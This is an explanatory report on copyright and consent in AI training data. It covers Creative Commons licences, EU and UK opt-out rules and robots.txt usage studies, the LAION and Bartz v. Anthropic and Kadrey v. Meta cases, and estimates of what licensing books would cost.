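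An author who chose CC BY also accepted competition. The BNC's contributors could object that a chatbot might replace their books, since nothing on the consortium's question sheet would have done so. The CC BY author had already allowed a rival publisher to print her whole book and keep the money, so it is harder for her to complain that a model might take some of her readers. She has a better complaint about credit, because it was the one thing she asked for and she probably won't get it.

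Many people who share their work nevertheless feel that AI companies have broken an understanding. In 2019 it emerged that IBM had built a facial recognition dataset largely from openly licensed photographs on Flickr. The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but the people in them had not agreed to help train surveillance technology. Open Future's *We need frameworks that balance sharing and consent* notes that such a photograph is personal data as well as a creative work, so the photographer's copyright licence cannot settle every question about its use. The same is true of writing about other people, such as a blog post about a friend's illness.

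Academics have also objected to the use of their work in language models. Library Learning Space (2025) summarises an article on this backlash by Martin Paul Eve, a professor of literature. Eve thinks new legal protection for researchers is unlikely. He sees more promise in ShareAlike licences, which could force companies that adapt open work to make their own work open. That would suit researchers who want knowledge to spread, but not those who want their work kept out of language models.

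Creative Commons holds that its licences matter only where copyright requires permission. If an exception already allows the training, the developer can ignore the licence's conditions, including a ban on commercial use. Where permission is necessary, Creative Commons accepts that people often read its licences as allowing training, and that this reading follows from how it designed them. It also says that it did not design them with profit-driven AI on this scale in mind, and that some people who use them are happy about training while others are not.

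A CC BY licence probably gives legal permission for training, provided that the developer can meet the attribution condition where it applies. It is weaker evidence of what the author wanted. The date of the licence would help here, because someone who chose CC BY in 2025 had heard of ChatGPT and chose it anyway. The Common Pile gathered most of its text in late 2024, so much of it must come from people who chose their licences before they could have known about ChatGPT. A developer who cared about this could favour recent licences, but would have even less text to train on.

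### Creative Commons' advice and its new contract

Some publishers have responded by recommending stricter licences. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes computer science research, now recommends one that forbids both commercial use and adaptations, according to Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026). Creative Commons thinks this is a mistake, and its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (September 2026) repeats its old advice to choose the most flexible licence that suits the author's purpose. A stricter licence won't stop a developer who can rely on a copyright exception, but it may stop a teacher from translating the text.

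This is reasonable legal advice, though it comes from an organisation that exists to promote sharing. It is less convincing in Britain, where commercial developers have few copyright exceptions to rely on. A British company that trained a commercial model on NonCommercial text might well need permission that the licence does not grant.

Creative Commons has also tried to offer an option between sharing everything and sharing nothing. In June 2025 it proposed CC Signals, a set of standard statements about how AI developers should treat a collection. Cable Green, who works on open education at Creative Commons, explained in *Invitation* (2025) that the signals would let organisations with large collections indicate how developers should contribute in return. A developer could ignore the signals without breaking any contract.

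People who responded to the proposal told Creative Commons that preferences without enforcement would not change much. Creative Commons considered rewriting its licences but decided against it, partly because they cover only copyright and do not let people add other restrictions. It also doubted that one licence could satisfy its users, some of whom see any attempt to control AI beyond copyright as a betrayal of open sharing.

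By November 2026 CC Signals had become a standard contract that an organisation will be able to require when a developer wants to download a whole collection or connect to it automatically. Creative Commons plans to release a test version in early 2027, according to *Advancing CC Signals* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Cambridge University Press & Assessment were among the organisations at a meeting about CC Signals in Chicago.

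The contract resembles the BNC's End User Licence, because the user has to accept conditions before receiving the files. It is likely to have the same weakness, since a developer who finds another copy of the text will not have accepted those conditions. The contract also lets the organisation that holds the collection set the conditions, so a library could set them for thousands of open books without asking the people who wrote them.

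If an individual author wants people to read and share her work but does not want developers to train AI on it, none of the six Creative Commons licences will reliably prevent the training. In its *CC License Guidance*, Creative Commons tells such authors that the only way to guarantee that AI never uses their work is "not to share it at all".

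## Opt-out rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, authors who put their work online can still refuse to let companies train AI on it, although the refusal does not always work. If they do not refuse, the exception for text and data mining may let companies use the work. The British government proposed a similar rule in 2024, but the creative industries strongly opposed it, and by March 2026 the government no longer preferred it.

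### The European exception step by step

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows a company to copy whole works for text and data mining without paying, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, on two conditions. The company must have lawful access to the work, for example because the web page is open to everyone or the company subscribes to the journal. The rights holder must also not have "expressly reserved" this use "in an appropriate manner".

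For online works, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to opt out. A printed book cannot carry a machine-readable signal, so some publishers put a notice on the copyright page instead. Penguin Random House began doing this in 2024.

The separate exception for scientific research has no opt-out. A university can mine a novel even if the novelist has reserved her rights, and a publisher cannot prevent this by contract. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) points out that Article 4 has no such protection against contracts, so a website's terms may also rule out commercial mining.

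Each country has written Article 4 into its own law, and the versions differ. In Germany, a reservation for an online work is effective only in machine-readable form. Poland also requires metadata, while Slovakia prescribes no form. An ordinary sentence on a publisher's website might therefore bar a developer from copying the site in Slovakia but not in Poland.

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided whether Article 4 covers the training of language models. Advocate General Szpunar thinks it generally does, but the judges may not answer the question in the case he advised on. In that case, a Hungarian news publisher sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and Szpunar found nothing to suggest that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He therefore called the questions about training hypothetical and described some of his views on such matters as provisional.

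The Munich court that ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics read the exception more narrowly. According to the summary on Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's online legal database, the exception covers copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not copies it makes in training the model. If other courts agree, an author who never opted out could still object when a model memorises her work.

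### What the AI Act requires of model makers

Under copyright law alone, an author has to find out that a developer copied her work and then sue. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also requires any company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of the content it used for training. A recital in the Act's introduction extends the opt-out requirement to models trained outside the EU, but recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and are not binding by themselves.

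A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to follow the instructions that websites give crawlers in a file called robots.txt, as well as other suitable machine-readable signals. They also promise not to bypass paywalls, to avoid known pirate sites, and to give rights holders somewhere to complain. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code states that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law.

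The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The Commission has been slower to settle which opt-outs count. It consulted on this from December 2025 to January 2026 but, according to Lawenda, had published no list of accepted signals by October. A developer that ignores robots.txt takes an obvious risk, because the code names that protocol. A developer's obligations are much less clear when the opt-out is a less common signal or a sentence in a website's terms.

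### How a website opts out

Website owners have used robots.txt since the 1990s, mainly to keep search engines away from certain pages. The file sits at a fixed address on the site and specifies which pages each crawler may fetch. To keep a site's text from OpenAI, the owner names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in the file and forbids it to fetch anything. The owner can do the same for CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl.

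Two newer methods let a site refuse a particular use of its content instead of a particular company's crawler. With the TDM Reservation Protocol, the site states in a separate file or in a page's metadata that it reserves its rights over text and data mining. Content Signals, which the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that can allow search engines but refuse AI training.

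Lawenda measured how often websites use these methods. In October 2026 he collected the signals from 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites found through Common Crawl. Instructions to crawlers and Content Signals were the main method for more than 93% of the opt-outs in every country. The TDM Reservation Protocol, which was designed for this purpose, was the main method for less than 2%. He estimated that fewer than one site in a thousand had an opt-out in its terms.

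### Who makes the decision

The directive lets the rights holder decide whether to opt out, but whoever runs the website controls its robots.txt file. A novelist whose publisher puts her first chapter online cannot edit the publisher's file. If she publishes stories on a blogging platform, the platform may write the file for her.

Lawenda found that platforms make many of these opt-out decisions. In August or September 2026, Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, began adding a line that refuses AI training to its customers' robots.txt files. Shop owners can change this, but about 60% of the Czech shops have the line, and it accounts for 78% of all Czech opt-outs. He calculates that without it, 0.84% of Czech sites would opt out instead of 3.82%. Most Czech opt-outs therefore come from online shops, which need them far less than novelists or newspapers do.

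Few site owners opt out when they have to switch the opt-out on themselves. Only 0.19% of the Squarespace sites in the study use the company's setting for AI crawlers, and at most 2.1% of sites that use Cloudflare have switched on its ready-made robots.txt. By contrast, 95% of shops on the Polish platform IdoSell have the opt-out, which the platform sets for them.

Shopkeepers in Poland are unlikely to object to AI training so much more often than Squarespace users. Most owners in both groups probably never looked at the setting, so a developer can infer little about their wishes from whether a site has an opt-out. Lawenda also notes that it is legally unclear whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's decision.

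### Other ways an opt-out can fail

A site owner who lists crawlers by name has to know which ones exist. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an earlier study of sites in AI training collections, found that among sites blocking at least one of the AI organisations it tracked, 91.5% blocked OpenAI and 83.4% blocked Common Crawl. These sites often left out Google, Meta and Cohere. Some robots.txt files named crawlers that the companies did not recognise, and others contradicted the site's own terms of service.

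A newspaper might use its robots.txt file to block OpenAI's crawler but allow one from a company that pays it. The list of blocked crawlers may also be incomplete because nobody has updated it since 2023. In a Dutch case about a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam held that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not enough to opt out.

A robots.txt file also applies only to the website that hosts it, so it does not cover copies of a work posted elsewhere. If a reader copies a short story from the author's website to a forum, the author's robots.txt has no effect there. The author could ask the forum to remove the story, but she would have to find it first, and a crawler may already have copied it.

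Opting out also does not change models that developers have already trained on an author's work. It can keep the work out of future models, provided that developers also remove it from their stored data.

### The LAION rulings on plain-language opt-outs

German courts have considered in most detail whether an opt-out written in ordinary language is valid. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, published a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to pictures, each with a description. To build it, LAION downloaded the pictures in 2021 and used software to check that the descriptions matched. One of the pictures was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke on a picture agency's website, and Kneschke sued LAION. The agency's terms banned "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

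The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 because LAION had made the copy for scientific research. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) describes the court's view that a dataset offered free to the public serves a non-commercial purpose, even if companies later use it commercially. The court did not need to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid opt-out, but it leaned towards the view that they were. The judges reasoned that AI systems can now understand sentences written for people, so an opt-out written this way may count as machine-readable (*Landmark Court Decision in the EU*).

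Kneschke appealed, and in December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) ruled against him on both points. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the court accepted that an agency can opt out on a photographer's behalf. But it held that this opt-out was not machine-readable, because Kneschke had not shown that software could have read it in the second half of 2021, when LAION made the copy.

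The appeal court's reasoning on dates may help authors in later cases. An opt-out sentence that was ineffective against 2021 software might be valid against a developer that copied the same page in 2026, since today's language models can easily interpret it. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* reads the judgment more strictly, as requiring a signal that a machine can act on as well as read. On this view, clear wording is not enough if a crawler would have to search through pages of legal terms to find it.

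The ruling on research is less helpful to authors. Even a valid opt-out would not have stopped LAION, because the research exception does not let authors opt out. Commercial developers can use LAION's dataset to find the pictures, but they still have to download the pictures themselves. They need a licence or an exception to do that, so opt-outs matter again at that stage.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that downloading the photograph was a reproduction and said the court must refer any open questions of European law to the EU Court of Justice, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The court will announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Until then, an author opting out in Germany would be unwise to rely on a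 plain-language opt-out alone.

### How much of the web is restricted

Few websites opt out, but the most popular sites and the largest sources of training text are more likely to. In Lawenda's study, the share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Sites on a list of the world's most popular sites were between 3.6 and 13 times more likely to opt out than the rest, and 31% of the German sites in the top 10,000 did so. *Consent in Crisis* found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to three training collections, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

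Journalism shows the same pattern. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, whom Lawenda cites, found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. A developer that respects every opt-out may therefore lose much more reputable news than misinformation, unless it pays for access to reputable sites or filters out misinformation.

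These figures are probably too low, at least for ordinary websites. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks it rarely appears in a list made from its archive. To measure the effect, Lawenda also randomly sampled 10,000 domains from the Slovak national register. Of the reachable sites, 4.3% opted out, compared with 2.9% for his Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

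### What respecting opt-outs costs a model

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compares the performance of models trained with and without web text subject to opt-outs, and calls the difference the "data compliance gap". It also tests what happens when a developer starts with a compliant model and adds the restricted text later.

The gap was close to zero for general knowledge but larger in specialised fields such as biomedical research, where leaving out the major publishers made the models worse. This is to be expected, because thousands of websites explain how vaccines work, but the details of a particular trial may appear in only one journal.

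The experiment used models with 1.5 billion weights and opt-outs from January 2025. A much larger model can learn more rare facts, so respecting opt-outs may harm it more. More sites have opted out since then, including the Shoptet shops, though losing their product descriptions is unlikely to affect a model much. The result is still good evidence that a developer could respect opt-outs in early 2025 without making a small general-purpose model much worse.

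### How Apertus applied opt-outs to old text

Apertus, the Swiss public model that did better than GPT-NL, shows how this works on a larger scale. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It has two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

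Most of that text came from old web archives. A newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 might have had no reason to do so in 2015, when Common Crawl saved its pages, so a developer could argue that the 2015 copy was free to use. The Apertus team applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to everything collected between 2013 and 2024, so the newspaper's later refusal also removed its older articles. This goes further than the Hamburg appeal court's ruling, which considered only whether the opt-out was valid when LAION made its copy.

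The team treated a site's text as usable if the site had no robots.txt file. This follows the logic of an opt-out, but it is hard on people who can no longer object. If an author died in 2018 and her website closed soon afterwards, nobody could add a robots.txt file to it in 2025, so her old pages would presumably have stayed in the data.

The team also tried to stop the model from reproducing its training texts word for word. It used the Goldfish objective, in which the training program skips some of the tokens in each passage when it adjusts the weights. The model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage, so it tends to make mistakes when reproducing it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this strongly reduced copying, even of texts that the model had been trained on 128 times. The BNC's makers had similarly promised to leave out a tenth of each short text, but the Apertus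 team still had to copy each text in full.

The team released a new version in October 2026, which can also understand images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that it outperforms its predecessor on nearly every test. The smaller model leads on knowledge among models of its size whose makers publish both the model and its data. But Xu and colleagues accept that such models still trail those whose makers publish only the weights, and the most capable models can't be downloaded at all. Respecting opt-outs is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because its measured effect on performance is small. Commercial developers also have much more money and computing power.

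Apertus 1.5 also shows why opting out late has limited effect. The developers continued training from the weights of the first version instead of starting from scratch. If a website first opted out in the summer of 2025, they could exclude its pages from the new training data, but the weights already contained whatever the first version had learned from those pages.

### What silence does to the numbers

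Suppose a developer wants to use the works of 100 rights holders. In this invented example, 40 would agree if asked, 10 would refuse and 50 would never reply. Under an opt-in rule, the developer can use the works of 40. Under an opt-out rule, it can use the works of 90 without anyone changing their mind, because the 50 who never reply count as if they had agreed.

Which rule makes more mistakes depends on what the silent 50 would have wanted, as the next table shows with two more invented cases.

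| | Works used | If 40 of the silent 50 were willing | If only 10 of the silent 50 were willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 40 | 40 willing people left out | 10 willing people left out |
| Opt-out | 90 | 10 unwilling people included | 40 unwilling people included |

Including an unwilling author's book is a worse mistake than leaving out a willing author's, because the unwilling author cannot get the book out afterwards. The willing author loses a possible fee or a little influence on the model, and the developer can ask her again next year. The BNC's makers could leave out texts whose owners never answered because they needed only a few thousand texts.

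The figure of 90 is also right only if all 10 refusals work. If four of the 10 people who refused blocked only OpenAI's crawler, another developer might take their works too and end up with 94.

### Britain's proposal and the case for each side

In December 2024, the British government asked for views on four options: leaving the law alone, strengthening copyright, allowing data mining without an opt-out, and allowing it with one. It preferred the last, combined with rules to make developers more open about their training data. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence impact assessment* explains that ministers thought the existing law failed to give rights holders control, make training transparent, or give developers access to text.

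AI developers can make a reasonable case for an opt-out rule. The writers of much of the web are hard to identify, and nobody could contact them all. An opt-out lets the minority who object withhold their work, while developers can still use the text of everyone who has no opinion. Developers can also train abroad, so a strict British law may drive away investment without keeping British books out of their models. But the government's assessment found the economic effect of the existing law uncertain, so it is hard to say how much Britain would gain from an opt-out.

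Authors and publishers replied that the proposal was unfair and impractical, according to Stevens & Bolton's *AI and copyright* (2026). It would reverse the usual copyright rule that anyone who wants to copy a work has to ask. A novelist would have to learn about the opt-out, work out how to use it, and trust companies to respect it, just to keep a right she already has. She might also lose income even if she was willing to license her book, since a company that can copy it for free until she objects has little reason to offer to pay her.

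The law scholar Thibault Schrepel doubts that refusal gives publishers much power. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), he criticises Szpunar for assuming that publishers can bargain with Google, when he says no competition authority has found that they can. A large newspaper group may be able to refuse and then negotiate a price, but a small website that depends on Google for its readers is in a much weaker position.

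The developers' case is strongest for ordinary web pages, where the writer is often anonymous and expects no payment. It is much weaker for books, because most recent books name an author and a publisher whom developers can ask for permission, and publishers already sell licences to train on books.

### How Britain dropped its preference

The consultation closed in February 2025 with more than 11,500 responses, according to Osborne Clarke. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reports that 3% of respondents backed the government's preferred option. People chose whether to respond, and those who felt threatened had the most reason to, so the figure does not measure support among the wider public. But it did show ministers that the option had very little support among the people who cared most.

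The dispute then held up the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other matters. The House of Lords repeatedly added clauses requiring AI companies to disclose what they had copied, and the Commons removed them each time. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026), the dispute ended in a compromise. The Act passed in 2025 did not change the rules on AI training, but it required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026.

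The government published both on the last permitted day. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option", and in the report it promised not to reform the law until it was confident about the effects. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) concludes that the government has ruled out a broad exception without an opt-out, but Osborne Clarke thinks every option is still open.

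Little seems to have happened since. In August 2026 the government responded to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had more than 10,000 signatures and called for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government offered only to look at best practice on transparency, as part of a review of how creators can control their work. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the minister for creative industries (*AI and copyright*, House of Commons, 2026) to ask when that review would appear, which minister was now responsible for the subject, and what the government was doing to support collective licences.

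A company that copies a novel in Britain to train a commercial model still needs a licence, and it cannot treat an author's failure to reply as permission.

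## Books copied without permission, and what asking would have cost

In the United States, companies that trained models on books without asking have been sued. Two cases in San Francisco, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, produced evidence about matters AI companies normally keep private, including where they got the books and how hard they tried to license them. This evidence and the prices in recent deals allow a rough estimate of what asking would have cost.

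### How Anthropic collected its books

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California for copying their books. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes the copying. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another. Many were duplicates; Anthropic had five pirated copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. It could have bought the books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

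For legal reasons, Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, though it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to get "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible. That spring he emailed major publishers once or twice about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had kept talking, as another large technology company soon did with one publisher. Hawtin, who had no money to offer, had pursued publishers for longer to get samples for the Written BNC2014.

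Turvey's team instead bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, and Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on them. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Authors earn nothing from second-hand sales, so many whose books were scanned received no money from Anthropic.

### What the judge allowed

Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use. He called the training highly "transformative", meaning that Anthropic used the books for a new purpose, and compared the model to a reader who learns to write from other people's books. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work, and Alsup wrote that their case would have been different if it had. He was willing to assume that the models had memorised the books almost word for word, because Anthropic's software filtered what users saw. The Munich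 court that ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics, by contrast, treated memorisation inside the model as infringement in itself.

He also accepted the scanning, because each digital copy replaced a paper copy and Anthropic did not pass it on. But he held that Anthropic had no right to the pirated library. The company had kept books there even after deciding never to train on them, and buying a copy later would not excuse the theft. He ordered a trial to decide the damages.

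On this view of the law, a developer in California can buy a used copy of a modern novel, scan it and train on it without permission, even if the novelist has refused in writing.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic settled in August 2025, before trial. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement in an American copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

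The settlement covers 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. These requirements excluded many of the books Anthropic had downloaded, probably including many British ones.

Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that this leaves about $3,127 for each claimed work. The author and publisher normally split this equally if the publishing contract is still in force. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so its share would be about $21 million.

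By 2 September 2026 two sets of lawyers had appealed over who should share the fees, and a copyright owner had appealed over the terms of the settlement. The copyright owner's appeal could delay the payments considerably. Even without a delay, Anthropic has until September 2027 to finish paying.

The settlement does not give Anthropic permission to use the books in future. Rights holders gave up their claims over copying and training that took place before 25 August 2025, but kept any claims over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic has done since. The $3,000 depends on what a jury might have awarded, so it is not a market price. Damages would have been about $362 million at the usual minimum of $750 a work, and $72 billion at the $150,000 maximum for deliberate infringement.

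An American class action is itself an opt-out scheme. An author who ignored the letters about this one has lost her claim against Anthropic and may get no money unless a co-owner of the book named her on a form. Only 350 rights holders validly opted out in time, removing 1,802 works, less than 0.4% of the total. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since brought their own lawsuits.

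### Why Meta gave up on licences

Meta tried harder than Anthropic to license books. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described Meta's licensing negotiations in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025).

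Meta approached several major publishers, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Some publishers did not answer, and only one proposed a price. Meta also found that publishers generally did not hold the right to license books for AI training. The authors did, and no organisation could license their rights collectively. Publishers that did hold the right often had it only for certain regions.

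Meta downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether books were worth training on, planning to buy licences if they were. In the spring of 2023, after staff had taken the matter to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies. It checked LibGen against some publishers' lists, found most of the books they were offering, and stopped negotiating.

Cambridge University Press did face the first of these obstacles when Hawtin asked for samples, and it later had to build a system for asking thousands of authors. But Meta does not seem to have got as far as asking authors. All 13 authors in the lawsuit said they were open to licensing their books, and none had heard from Meta or any other AI company. Meta had asked publishers for a right that mostly belonged to authors, and gave up when it had a free copy of what it wanted. Its experience is therefore weak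 evidence that licensing was impossible.

### Whether lost licence fees count as harm

The authors in both cases argued that unlicensed training deprived them of fees they could have earned from AI companies, and that the judges should count this as harm to the market for their books.

Both judges rejected the argument. Chhabria thought it circular, because anyone who copies without paying avoids a possible licence fee. If that fee counted as harm, this part of the test would favour the copyright owner in every case. Alsup was willing to assume that a market for training licences could develop, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it. Rights holders can reply that publishers have already sold such licences for large sums. This shows that buyers exist, but it does not answer Chhabria's objection, which would apply however many licences were sold.

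The judges disagreed about competition from books written with AI. Alsup thought authors had no more right to complain about it than about schools that teach children to write well. Chhabria called this comparison "inapt", because one person with a language model can produce countless books in very little time. He expected romances and spy novels to suffer more than the work of famous authors, and thought AI books might keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed.

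Meta still won, because the 13 authors had presented no real evidence that Llama would reduce their sales. Chhabria stressed that his ruling applied only to them, and he expected authors with better evidence to win often. He dismissed the warning that rulings against AI companies would stop the development of AI. If the companies needed the books as badly as they said, he wrote, they would find a way to pay for them.

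### The rulings of 2026

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, in the first federal appeal on fair use in AI training. Ross had trained its legal search tool on headnotes from the legal database Westlaw, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's use was not fair because it wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for much the same purpose.

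Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out how different the case was from those about chatbots. Ross's tool did not write anything new, and headnotes are less creative than novels. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court also stressed this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expected its reasoning to be tested in such cases almost at once.

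Each side's response to the ruling fits its own interests. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court should not have protected the headnotes so readily and did fair use a disservice. The ruling probably matters most to publishers of reference works and news, because a chatbot that answers a reader's question competes with them more directly than with a novelist. The ruling does not bind the courts in California or New York.

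The next important decision is likely to come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is considering a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026) has told the court that "robust" markets for training licences exist and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against a developer. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that training is fair use and calls the litigation the most important opportunity yet to settle the matter. Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that American courts had not settled it as of 5 November 2026.

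### How many permissions a training set would need

The companies with the most capable models generally do not publish the size of their training sets, so the best figures come from more open developers. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and Qwen3 8B, a small Chinese model, was trained on 36 trillion in 2025. A frontier model of 2026 may well have needed more.

The next table compares these sets with the BNC's 130 million tokens. It assumes that an average book has 100,000 words, or 130,000 tokens, and that a developer uses each text once.

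| | 15 trillion tokens | 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Size in BNCs | 115,000 | 277,000 |
| Samples needed at 40,000 words each | 290 million | 690 million |
| Share filled by 500,000 whole books | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Share filled by seven million whole books | 6% | 2.5% |

No developer could fill such a set using the BNC's method. Sending 690 million permission letters at a thousand a day would take almost 1,900 years, and there are far fewer books than that to ask about. Even Anthropic's entire pirated library, if it had contained no duplicates, would have supplied only a few per cent of the text.

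Alsup's estimates were lower: he wrote that Anthropic would have needed millions of books to train each model on books alone, and hundreds of thousands if books were a small part of the mixture. Five million books contain about 650 billion tokens, so the first estimate fits a much smaller training set than those in the table. The second is more useful here because developers mix books with other text. Half a million is a reasonable estimate of how many books a developer might want, and it is close to the number in the settlement.

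### What books add to a model

The evidence from both cases suggests that books are worth much more than their share of the text. That would give a developer a reason to include them despite the trouble, even if they make up less than 1% of it.

One Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". An expert witness for the company described books as "long but consistent". A model learns to use a long stretch of text well by training on long passages that hold together, and most web pages are too short for this. Books also tend to be better written and edited. Anthropic wanted its models to learn from writing that "an editor would approve of", and came to see books as the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model.

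The Meta employee's comment is more persuasive than the expert's because the employee was discussing what to collect, while the expert was giving evidence in a lawsuit. Neither judge reported a measurement of how much worse a model would be without books. The Mímir researchers in Norway measured this and found that books tended to help, but fiction did not.

According to Alsup, Anthropic could also have managed without the books by spending more on writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones, and computing. The books were therefore worth at most what these substitutes would have cost to Anthropic, and nobody has published that figure.

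Chhabria accepted that a model learns more from a complete book than from half of one, and both judges thought it reasonable to copy entire works. A 40,000-word BNC sample would still provide about 52,000 tokens of continuous text, far more than an ordinary web page. Samples of that length might keep much of the benefit of training on whole books, although they would leave out the endings of most novels.

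However, no single book matters much. Alsup observed that using any one of them was "about as reasonable as the next", so each author has as little bargaining power as the BNC's contributors had.

### What half a million books would cost

The price of 500,000 books depends mostly on whether the developer has to pay for permission or only for a copy.

| Basis for the price | Per book | 500,000 books |
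|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning a used copy (assumed cost) | $10 | $5 million |
| Average income per book at Wiley's Nexus | Under $200 | Under $100 million |
| The Anthropic settlement | $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
| The HarperCollins licence | $5,000 | $2.5 billion |

The Nexus figure is probably too low, because buyers may not have licensed every book in the catalogue. The HarperCollins figure may be too high, since a buyer of half a million books would expect a discount. But that licence lasts only three years, so a developer would have to pay again to train on the books after that.

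Meta's $100 million would have paid for 20,000 books at HarperCollins's price, or 4% of the half million. But Meta could have afforded to spend more. According to Chhabria's order, it expected generative AI to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue in 2025, and between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Paying HarperCollins's price for all half million books would have cost $2.5 billion, which is about the revenue expected for 2025 but only about half of 1% of the lower ten-year forecast. Anthropic, a much younger company, has agreed to pay $1.5 billion and received no future rights in return.

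A large developer could therefore pay for permission to use books and still build its models. It has little reason to pay while scanning a book costs a tiny fraction of licensing it and American judges accept scanning. A university or a small company could afford the scans but not the licences, so requiring payment at these prices would leave the large companies with fewer competitors.

### What it costs to find the owners of books

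In *Bartz*, Anthropic argued that negotiating with rights holders would cost more than the licences were worth to it. Judge Alsup thought the evidence could support either side. The settlement is a good test of one part of that cost, because it required finding and writing to the owners of nearly half a million books.

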